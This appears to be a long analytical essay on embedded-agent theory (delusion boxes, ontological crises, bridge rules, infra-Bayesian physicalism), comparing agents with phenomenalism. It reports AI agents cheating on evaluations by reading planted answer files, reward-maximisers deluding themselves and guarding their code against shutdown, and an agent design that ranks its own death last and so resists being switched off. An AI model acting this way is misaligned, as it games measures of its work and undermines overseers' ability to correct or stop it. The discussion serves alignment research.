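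An agent that maximises reward would set the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the box exists, and would average 0.5 per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least 0.7 per step. Not trying has an expected reward of at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, even if the agent would get the maximum reward whenever there is no box. In general, if the average reward from leaving an existing box unused is r, the agent will try to use the box once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 in this example.

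A goal-seeking agent will also use the box if its goal is defined by what it observes. Suppose the goal is to see a finished house, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. Building the house takes 10 steps, but the box can produce the right images in 3. The images are therefore worth 2^7 = 128 times as much as the house, so the agent will try the box even if it assigns only a 1% chance to the box existing. An agent built to predict its inputs correctly will use the box too, because it can fill its inputs with something easy to predict, such as endless zeros.

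The exception is an agent that wants to learn as much as possible, by seeking percepts that rule out many programs. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not use the box consistently, because the box only gives back what the agent told it to. The agent's utility is still a function of its history, so not every such function leads to self-delusion. But the agent has no reason to help the colony, which will never send it any data. To have one, it would need to value something other than percepts.

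Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, the reward-maximising agent then behaves like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact, because its original code keeps the box set to the maximum. An agent that cares only about its percepts may therefore still have a strong interest in the world around it, including any people who might switch it off.

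Many trained agents also pursue a good score at the expense of the work it is meant to measure. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. In one task, the agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but a file on the computer contains the coordinates. The agents' overall cheating scores ranged from 11% to 78%. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). These results show that training can produce agents that exploit a measure of success, but not that the agents value their own percepts. An agent might look up an answer only because similar shortcuts worked in training.

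### Utility computed from a model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a way to avoid the delusion box. In an everyday example, Hibbard can't see his dogs, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and wants them to be happy. Watching a film changes what he sees and hears but not what he believes about the dogs, so it can't satisfy that wish.

An agent of this kind first learns a model q of its environment from its history. It then calculates the utility of a history h by averaging over the latent states that the model might have gone through:

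u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over every sequence of latent states z.

In Hibbard's first example, the world has three on-off variables and the agent observes two of them. The agent gets 1 unit of utility whenever its action matches the variable it can't observe, and it can replace its observations with anything it likes. The variables normally follow a fixed pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance of a slip. While the agent watches, it can work out the hidden variable from what it saw a step earlier. It leaves its observations alone because, if it replaced them, it would miss the slips. Its predictions of the hidden variable would gradually get worse, and its expected utility would drift down from 1 towards 1/2.

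*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, while one that values reward has a strong incentive to do so. Hibbard objected privately that model-based utility was different in spirit from this kind of function.

Hibbard's agent has a reason to avoid the delusion box only as long as it needs more information. If the world is deterministic and the agent already has an accurate model, it can predict the hidden variable forever without observing it, so it neither gains nor loses anything by using the box.

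The left-hand side of Hibbard's formula is a function of the history, so any utility over latent states can be converted into a utility over histories once we fix the model or the weights of the programs. In the colony example, the resulting function assigns 98.9999 to a history in which the agent sends the supplies. But calculating that number requires working out what happens to the colony in each program. A designer who wants to use only the history must therefore use a function that either ignores the colony or implicitly contains a model of the world.

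A further difficulty is that the designer has to define the utility function before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can build in a model from the start. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, model-based utility is impossible. The physical world is in between. The designer can write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and add descriptions and photographs of John Smith. The agent must then find a match in its learned model, and it might find none or several. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists but doesn't say how it would work.

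### When the agent's model changes

Even a successful match can fail later. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the function may no longer apply to anything in the model. An ontology is an account of what kinds of thing there are, so de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

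An agent such as AIXI, whose utility is defined over percepts, avoids the crisis because the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. De Blanc still finds this design unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any reward signal is only a stand-in for those effects.

De Blanc instead translates states of the new model into states of the old one and then applies the old utility function. An algorithm looks for translations in both directions such that each model can be used to simulate the other. If we translate a state, run the other model for one step and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the first model would have predicted. The two models should also predict nearly the same percepts.

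In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The algorithm matches each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

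The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see its goal. To test the method on the colony, suppose the old and new models both have two states, "thriving" and "dead", which produce the same percepts. If neither state ever changes, swapping them fits as well as matching them correctly, and the method can't determine which one to value. But if a thriving colony can die and a dead one can't recover, swapping them fits worse because it reverses the change, so the method picks the correct match. An agent can therefore sometimes use how a state behaves in the model to identify it, even if the agent will never perceive that state. A light bulb that burns out follows the same pattern, though, so a realistic model would need much more detail before only one thing in it matched a thriving colony.

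De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

The essay *Ontology identification* shows what can go wrong without a good translation. It describes an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. To make the carbon atoms easy to find, the designers allow only hypotheses in which the world is made of indivisible atoms. The agent then sees evidence of nuclear physics. None of its hypotheses describes atoms with parts, so the simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make more diamond in the imaginary world around that computer and would place no value on diamonds in ours.

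An agent that valued people could make the same mistake if its designers treated people as basic objects. It would also face questions that no discovery in physics could settle. After learning about neutrons, the diamond-maker has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities that make us care about humans and lack others. The agent could know every fact about chimpanzee brains and still not know how much to care about chimpanzees. Asking its programmers might help, but the agent would first have to identify them in its new model of the world.

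### Translation in the other direction

Translational phenomenalists tried to translate statements about physical things into statements about experience. The designer of an agent that helps the colony works in the other direction, starting with programs that output percepts and trying to identify which of their latent states, if any, are people. Phenomenalists never found a general rule for their translation, and *Ontology identification* argues that there is no general rule for finding diamonds in an arbitrary program that predicts percepts. One such program might simulate a different universe in which an advanced civilisation predicts what our agent will see next. To count the diamonds in our world, the designer's rule would have to find that civilisation and read its members' thoughts.

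But the designer has more freedom than the phenomenalists did. Their translations could use only sensory terms, so Chisholm could always raise a counterexample such as numb fingers or a blue lamp. A designer can use photographs, anatomy and any other knowledge about people. *Ontology identification* suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses that describe causes explicitly, so that a designer could point to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This resembles the matching by causes in Yudkowsky's example of the sun, and it doesn't require defining "diamond" in terms of percepts.

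The designer's rule also doesn't have to be exact, whereas a single counterexample refutes a claim that two statements mean the same. If the rule for finding people misses a tenth of the colonists, the agent counts only 90 of the 100 units of good. Sending the supplies is still worth about 89, and the agent makes the right choice unless the rule misses about 99% of the colonists. In a dispute in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant argues that no method can be safe unless there is a true boundary between diamonds and everything else. Another replies that the boundary needn't settle every case, such as a diamond that someone takes apart and reassembles molecule by molecule. The colony example supports the second participant, because the agent can decide to send supplies without settling every question about who counts as a person.

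Small errors become more serious when the agent can exploit them. Suppose the rule counts shop dummies as people, and a warehouse of dummies would cost 1 unit and score 1,000. The agent will build the warehouse instead of sending the supplies. A powerful agent would search for exceptions, as Chisholm had to when arguing against Lewis, because they give it the highest score for the lowest cost.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one model's concepts are certain to have counterparts in another. Suppose Alice and Bob have models that make the same predictions about two observations. Each model has a latent variable that accounts for everything the observations have in common, so that anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about one observation from the other. For Bob's variable to determine Alice's whatever model he uses, it must be possible to work out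 Alice's from either observation alone. For example, someone could tell the colour of a bicycle in a photograph from either of two small patches.

This condition is necessary. Bob might use the first observation itself as his variable, since anyone who knows it can learn nothing more about it from the second. His variable would then determine Alice's only if hers could be worked out from the first observation. The same argument applies to the second. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the condition is sufficient, and that the result holds approximately when the models meet the conditions only approximately.

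The colony's survival fails this condition completely, because no percept reveals it. So nothing guarantees that every program with the right predictions contains information about whether the colony survives. The designer may still be able to find that information in some programs. If a program uses the same code to compute people nearby and people in the colony, the designer could learn to recognise the nearby people in the program, using plenty of percepts to check the results, and then apply the same test to the colony. This is a version of Yudkowsky's view that belief in unseen things should follow from well-tested general laws.

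The method fails for programs that compute only the agent's surroundings and contain no colony. The calculation of 98.9999 left these out. If they have 60% of the weight and the designer treats them as worlds without a colony, sending the supplies is worth only about 39. If they have more than 99%, the agent won't send them. It isn't obvious that the designer should treat these programs this way, since a program that leaves out the colony may be an incomplete description of a world that has one. Solomonoff's rules don't distinguish such a description from a world without a colony, because they treat every program as a complete hypothesis, but only about the percepts.

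The comparison with phenomenalism is therefore partly right. Both projects need a general way of connecting percepts to ordinary things, and nobody has one. But the best-known reason the phenomenalists failed is that they had to make this connection in purely sensory terms, and the designer doesn't. The designer's task is hard because the possible programs vary enormously and the agent will exploit any mistake.

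### Altruism without a real world

A verificationist might reply that it is meaningless to say that the colony exists, so there was never anything to find. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky maintains that it is true, though untestable, that a ship still exists after it crosses the horizon. *This Territory Does Not Exist* calls such claims meaningless, but concedes that the colony is a hard case. If it is meaningless to say that other people exist, it is unclear in what sense helping them can be good.

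The essay gives two replies. The first is that helping the colonists is no harder to justify than helping a neighbour. The author thinks it is also meaningless to ask whether a neighbour has inner experiences, but expects our ordinary reasons for helping neighbours to hold anyway, so the reasons for helping the colonists should hold too. The second is that realism doesn't provide a foundation for altruism either, because accepting that the world is real doesn't give anyone a great argument for helping others.

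The reply about realism is right that a selfish person who becomes convinced that the colonists exist has no new reason to care about them. But an altruist already cares, and only needs to know whether there is anyone to help. A realist can treat the colonists' existence as a matter of fact and assign it a probability.

The verificationist can say that the supplies are for the people in the map we use to predict our experiences. But a map without the colonists would predict our experiences just as well, and the essay rejects the question of which map is real. Sending the supplies is worth 99 units on a map with the colonists and −1 on a map without them. In the comments, the author says that realism shouldn't affect anyone's decisions unless those decisions depend on incoherent claims. This decision depends on a claim the author considers incoherent. The verificationist can follow the more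 convenient map, but then has to explain why convenience should decide whether the colonists get their supplies.

The comparison with the neighbour helps only in part. No percept settles what the neighbour or the colonists feel. But if we leave food on the neighbour's doorstep, we can go back and see whether the neighbour ate it. Every map that predicts our experiences well has to account for what we find there, but it doesn't have to include the colony.

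Phenomenalists can reject the verificationist's position. Pelczar treats everybody's experiences as basic, so on his view the colonists' happiness is as real as anything can be, whether or not anyone on Earth hears of it. Phenomenalists can also distinguish a real launch from a film of a model rocket, because a person standing at the launch site would have different experiences in the two cases. An agent whose utility depends only on its own percepts ignores both other people's experiences and the experiences someone might have had, so it values a much narrower range of things than phenomenalists believe exist.

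## Whether agents with physicalist hypotheses avoid these problems

AIXI has trouble locating itself, foreseeing damage to itself and valuing anything it will never perceive. These problems count against phenomenalism in particular only if they arise because AIXI's hypotheses are about percepts. We can test this by looking at agents with physicalist hypotheses, which describe the whole world and treat the agent as part of it. If those agents have the same problems, having hypotheses about percepts can't be the only cause.

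### Why learners need bridge rules

Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, argues that an agent would need a bridge rule even if it had a complete physical description of the world that included its percepts as physical events. Any learner has percepts, which bring in new information, and a model of the world, which changes in response. Without percepts, Cai would never change its model of the tiles. Without the model, Cai would see colours but expect nothing. With both but no bridge rule, Cai would see colours but couldn't tell which hypothesis they supported. The argument holds even if percepts are only physical states of the agent.

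Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014) describes a version of Cai with richer bridge rules. This Cai believes that its body is made of tiles, with a sensor on the left and a motor on the right. Its rules let it predict that one change to the tiles would turn its colours into smells, and that another would end its experience. If Cai wants as many grey tiles as possible, it can work out that a broken sensor would leave it acting on worse information, which would mean fewer grey tiles. It will therefore protect the sensor, although nobody programmed it to.

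The new Cai still has to specify its location, which makes its hypotheses longer, just as it does for a percept-predicting agent. Its bridge rule may even be longer, because it also covers damage. The added length is therefore not limited to agents that resemble phenomenalists. Cai also can't use its own data to directly check what the rule says about its destruction. As Bensinger points out, nobody can update after dying, so an agent has to reach a correct belief about its own death beforehand.

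### An agent that never updates

Bensinger knew of one design that might not need bridge rules. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai devised, an agent chooses in advance a complete policy that specifies an action for every input it might receive. It never changes the weights of its hypotheses afterwards. For example, it might consider two universes. In one, a machine running the agent's code receives the input "red", and pressing a button does 1 unit of good. In the other, the machine receives "white", and pressing the button does 1 unit of harm. The best policy is to press the button if the input is "red" and not if it is "white". An agent with this policy acts as if it had learned from its percept which universe it was in, but it hasn't used the percept to change the weight of any hypothesis.

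The agent still has to know what its policy would do in each universe. Dai argued that it can work this out by drawing physical conclusions from mathematics, which intelligent agents have to do anyway. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer will ever find positive whole numbers for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n greater than 2. What the agent's code outputs for a given input is also a mathematical fact, with consequences wherever a machine runs that code. So the agent can work out what would happen in each universe if its code gave a certain output, without a special rule about experiences. It would also have a reason to avoid the anvil, because far less would depend on its code once the anvil had crushed the machine running it.

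Yudkowsky replied that this might explain one part of how bridge rules work, but that it leaves several questions open:

- Which universes should the agent consider, and how much weight should each one get?
- How does the agent recognise a process that carries out the same computation as its own code?
- How can it reason about large objects without simulating every atom?
- How should an agent made of parts modify itself?

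He also asked what happens when the agent gets a new sensor. A policy defined over camera frames doesn't specify how to act on microphone input.

Dai thought that reducing a problem to one that people have to solve anyway counts as solving it. The reduction is useful, since one general method could replace a separate bridge rule in every hypothesis. But somebody has to supply the method, and recognising the agent's own computation is very close to the original problem of location. An updateless agent has to work out which physical events amount to its code receiving an input, instead of which ones are its percepts.

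### How to tell which programs a universe runs

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism for this. Its main idea, as Kosoy explains in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, is that a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different.

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about computations and physical states. Let Γ be the set of ways the outputs of programs could turn out. For a single program that outputs 0 or 1, Γ = {0, 1}. Let Φ be the set of possible physical states, where each state is a whole history of the universe. Each hypothesis can use its own terms for these states, such as atoms or quantum fields. The hypothesis, Θ, specifies which pairs (γ, φ) are possible, where γ is in Γ and φ is in Φ.

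Next, we represent how much the physical world determines about the outputs with a set α, which contains every member of Γ that is compatible with the physical world. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If every member of α gives the answer 63, the universe runs this computation somewhere. If some members give 16 and others give 42, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has, for instance, entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

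The bridge transform takes a hypothesis about pairs (γ, φ) and produces one about triples (γ, α, φ). In the simplest case, without probabilities, a triple is possible if it passes this test:

γ is in α, and Θ allows the pair (γ′, φ) for every γ′ in α.

In other words, we must be able to swap the actual output for any other output in α without changing the physical state. Suppose a screen displays the program's output. Θ allows an output of 0 with a screen showing 0, and an output of 1 with a screen showing 1. If the screen shows 0, α = {0, 1} fails the test, because the swap gives an output of 1 with a screen showing 0, which Θ does not allow. Only α = {0} passes, so the universe runs the program. If the screen stays blank whatever the output is, α = {0, 1} passes too, and the universe may not be running the program.

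Some cases fall in between. Suppose a light comes on with a probability of 80% if the output is 0 and 30% if it is 1. With either output, the light has at least a 30% chance of being on and at least a 20% chance of being off. Together, these make up a 50% probability that the physical world doesn't depend on the output. The probability that the universe runs the program is therefore at least the remaining 50%.

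### Why ordinary probability won't do

The swap test breaks down if each hypothesis is a single probability distribution. Suppose an agent gives a program's outputs 0 and 1 a probability of exactly 1/2 each, and the screen is blank either way. If we change every 0 to a 1, the output 1 gets a probability of 1, which contradicts the hypothesis. The test fails, so we would have to conclude that a universe with a blank screen is running the program. We would conclude the same about practically every program, which would make the transform useless.

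Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by making each hypothesis a set of probability assignments. If the set includes every probability for the output from 0 to 1, the result of the swap is always in the set. The agent judges each policy by the worst result that any member of the set predicts, not by an average over the set.

Another reason Kosoy gives for using sets is that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't have a complete description of it. With a set, the agent can make definite predictions about some things and none about the rest. In a stream like Kusum's, where unpredictable questions alternate with answers that follow a rule, the agent could predict the answers without guessing probabilities for the questions.

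### Finding the agent

The agent knows its own code, G, which takes a history of percepts and actions as input and outputs the next action. It can use G to look for itself in the physical world that a hypothesis describes. To find out whether the hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent asks whether that world would be different if G, given a red room as input, returned "lift the left arm" rather than "lift the right arm". If so, the universe runs G on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

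Like the phenomenalists, Kosoy and Appel rely on conditionals. But whereas phenomenalists said what physical things are using claims about what people would experience, Kosoy and Appel say what an agent perceives using claims about how the physical world would differ.

To choose a policy π, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis and keeps only the cases in which G follows π. It then calculates:

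loss of π = max Σ ω(γ, α) · L(γ, α).

Here ω is a probability assignment, the sum is over every γ and α, and the maximum is over every ω that remains. The loss L measures how bad an outcome is. The agent takes a weighted average of these worst-case losses over its hypotheses and picks the policy with the lowest average. It ignores cases in which somebody simulates it waking up with invented memories, because it couldn't learn anything if it had to doubt its whole past.

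The physical state φ doesn't appear in the loss function. A physicalist agent of this kind values only computations, such as those that make up a person's life. It can therefore replace atoms with quantum fields in its hypotheses without redefining what it values, which avoids de Blanc's ontological crisis.

### The monotonicity principle

One strange consequence of the theory, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, is that the agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer programs. This follows from the swap test. If a triple passes with a large α, it also passes with any smaller α that still contains γ, because there are fewer swaps to check. A smaller α means that the universe settles more outputs, and so runs more programs. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy defends this by pointing out that a more detailed description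 of the world might always reveal further computations.

Kosoy's example is an agent that cares only about whether it experiences a red room and whether it experiences a green one. Suppose that we want it to hate the red room and like the green one, and give it the losses in the second column. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rooms the agent is sure to experience | Loss we gave it | Worst loss, if it may also experience the others |
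|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The agent acts on the third column. It doesn't prefer experiencing neither room to experiencing only the red one, since it can't rule out the red room anyway. For the same reason, it won't try to avoid the red room if its life already includes the green one.

More generally, for such an agent the end of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and creating another world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. A selfish agent of this kind will always rank its own death last, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. AIXI, by contrast, prefers death if all its rewards are negative.

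Kosoy and Appel admit people seem to have preferences that break this rule. They suggest the practical harm may be small, since the agent would go wrong mainly when every option was terrible or when it could create several separate worlds, some good and some bad. But the rule also prevents the agent from making an ordinary moral judgement. In the case of the box that tortures someone for 50 years and destroys the evidence, the agent couldn't object to the torture itself. It would open the box only if that made the universe run some other program it valued.

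Ogren removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the cases in which the universe runs as little as possible. If the screen is blank whatever the program outputs, this transform keeps α = {0, 1} and drops α = {0} and α = {1}. The agent can then be certain that the program isn't running, and can prefer this. In the two-room example, it can act on the losses we gave it. Ogren also proves that the results are consistent, meaning that a hypothesis never specifies a program's output unless the universe runs the program.

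Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to interfere with learning, because the verdict would depend on how detailed the hypothesis is. Suppose a hypothesis describes only the outside of the torture box, which looks the same whatever happens inside. Under the conservative transform, an agent with this hypothesis concludes that nobody is being tortured, but it would conclude that somebody is if the hypothesis also described the inside. Under the original transform, the first hypothesis leaves the question open, so adding detail only narrows down the possibilities. Ogren's version still seems better for an agent that is supposed to prevent suffering, because the agent can correct its mistake by looking inside the box, while an agent with the original transform has no reason to care what it finds there.

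### Locating the observer

Infra-Bayesian physicalism mostly shifts the problem of location elsewhere rather than solving it, though it may make the problem easier. Because its hypotheses don't single out the agent's camera, the idea that gravity doubles when the camera goes black takes 220 bits to describe instead of 20, as in the earlier example.

The theory also offers some protection against deception. Kosoy imagines beings in a simple universe who simulate an agent's percepts and store them somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons. If the bridge rule for reading the spins is 100 bits shorter than the rule for a real camera, a percept-predicting agent will favour the simulation by 2^100 to 1, other things being equal. The simulators could make accurate predictions until the agent trusted them, then make a false one that led it to do something irreversible. A physicalist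 agent doesn't prefer the simulation for its shorter bridge rule, so the simulators lose their main advantage.

It is unclear how many bits the agent saves overall, because each hypothesis has to link program outputs to physical states. When Filan asks how much work it takes to specify this link, Kosoy answers that the agent starts with hypotheses containing many different links and uses evidence to choose between them. The agent saves no bits if describing how a real computer's behaviour depends on G takes as many as a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel don't settle this in their original work, because they neither define a specific simplicity weighting for hypotheses nor prove a limit on the agent's losses while it learns.

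Researchers have made some progress in applying the method to realistic physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats an agent and its environment as a single quantum system and uses the bridge transform to work out which copies of the agent exist and what they have observed.

Copies of an agent cause a further difficulty for physicalist hypotheses. In the earlier case of a million identical agents in sealed rooms, a physicalist agent does not assign a probability to being in any particular room, because the theory doesn't count copies with the same history. Kosoy thinks counting them makes no sense. For instance, if a computer performs every step twice to guard against errors, it is unclear whether it runs one copy of a program or two.

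But the agents still have to decide how to bet. Kosoy and Appel propose a selfish loss function that counts only the best-off copy. If all the agents bet that they are in room 1, one of them wins, and if they all bet against it, 999,999 win. The agent is indifferent between these policies because at least one copy wins either way. Its bet now depends on how its designer chose to combine the copies' outcomes, rather than on how a programmer would write the room numbers.

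### Damage to the agent

The physicalist design solves the part of the anvil problem that concerns what an agent can represent. Once an anvil has crushed the computer, nothing in the physical world depends on what G would output next, so the universe no longer runs G there. The agent doesn't need a special rule for this, because it can learn what anvils do to computers by watching other robots and apply that to its own computer.

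An agent with physicalist hypotheses can also foresee that it will make bad decisions. If alcohol changes how a machine chooses, the machine is no longer running G but a different program, whose behaviour the agent can predict as it would anything else's. Unlike AIXI, the agent therefore has a reason to hand over its car keys before it starts drinking.

Only an agent with a finite program can use this solution, so Kosoy and Appel's theory has no exact counterpart to AIXI. The solution also doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent that has never seen an anvil fall may still pull the rope, as a person might.

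### Other minds

The physicalist agent treats other people the same way it treats itself. It locates itself by checking whether the universe runs the program G, and it can check the same for a program that represents somebody else. Neither program has a special place in the theory. By contrast, a percept-predicting agent's formula extracts only one observer's percepts.

The bridge transform assumes that a person's experiences occur whenever the universe runs the right program, so it doesn't solve the old problem of whether other people have feelings. Pelczar would reject this assumption, because he thinks that bodies could behave as ours do without any experience. On his view, knowing which programs the universe runs would leave open whether other people have experiences.

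The assumption also affects how the agent may think. Ogren points out that if an agent simulates a suffering person in full detail, the universe runs that person's program. An agent that wants to avoid this has to use rough estimates instead, much as people can tell that they would dislike something without experiencing it.

### Value

An agent with a loss function over computations can care about a colony it will never see, so the physicalist design solves the problem caused by AIXI's rewards being percepts. But this advantage isn't unique to physicalist hypotheses, since an agent that considers the same programs as AIXI can also care about the colony if its utility function is over latent states.

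The designer of either agent has to say what counts as a thriving colony. For the physicalist agent, this means specifying the programs that make one up. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants paperclips. Its designer picks a theory of physics in which "paperclip" has a clear definition, and the agent then wants the universe to run simulations of that physics with many paperclips in them. This moves the task of identification from the agent's hypotheses to the designer's specification. But the real world might follow the chosen physics only approximately, and it may then not run exactly the programs the designer had in mind.

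The theory also doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. Suppose the agent can send supplies to the colony, which loses it 1 unit of value, or run the programs of a thriving colony on a computer at home, which loses it 0.5. Both options produce the computations that it values at 100 units, so it will choose the simulation. It then has no reason to send the supplies as well, because a second copy of the same computations adds no value. If running the right programs is enough to create happy people, the simulation gives the designer what they wanted with a smaller loss. If not, it achieves no more of what they wanted than filming a model rocket would.

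Both designs also depend on prior weights that no evidence can correct. A rule that makes the colony vanish beyond the agent's horizon may add 220 bits to a physicalist hypothesis, compared with 20 bits to a hypothesis about percepts, because the physicalist hypothesis doesn't already specify an observer. But the 220-bit figure depends on the language in which we write the hypotheses, so the physicalist agent could also wrongly abandon the colonists and never find out.
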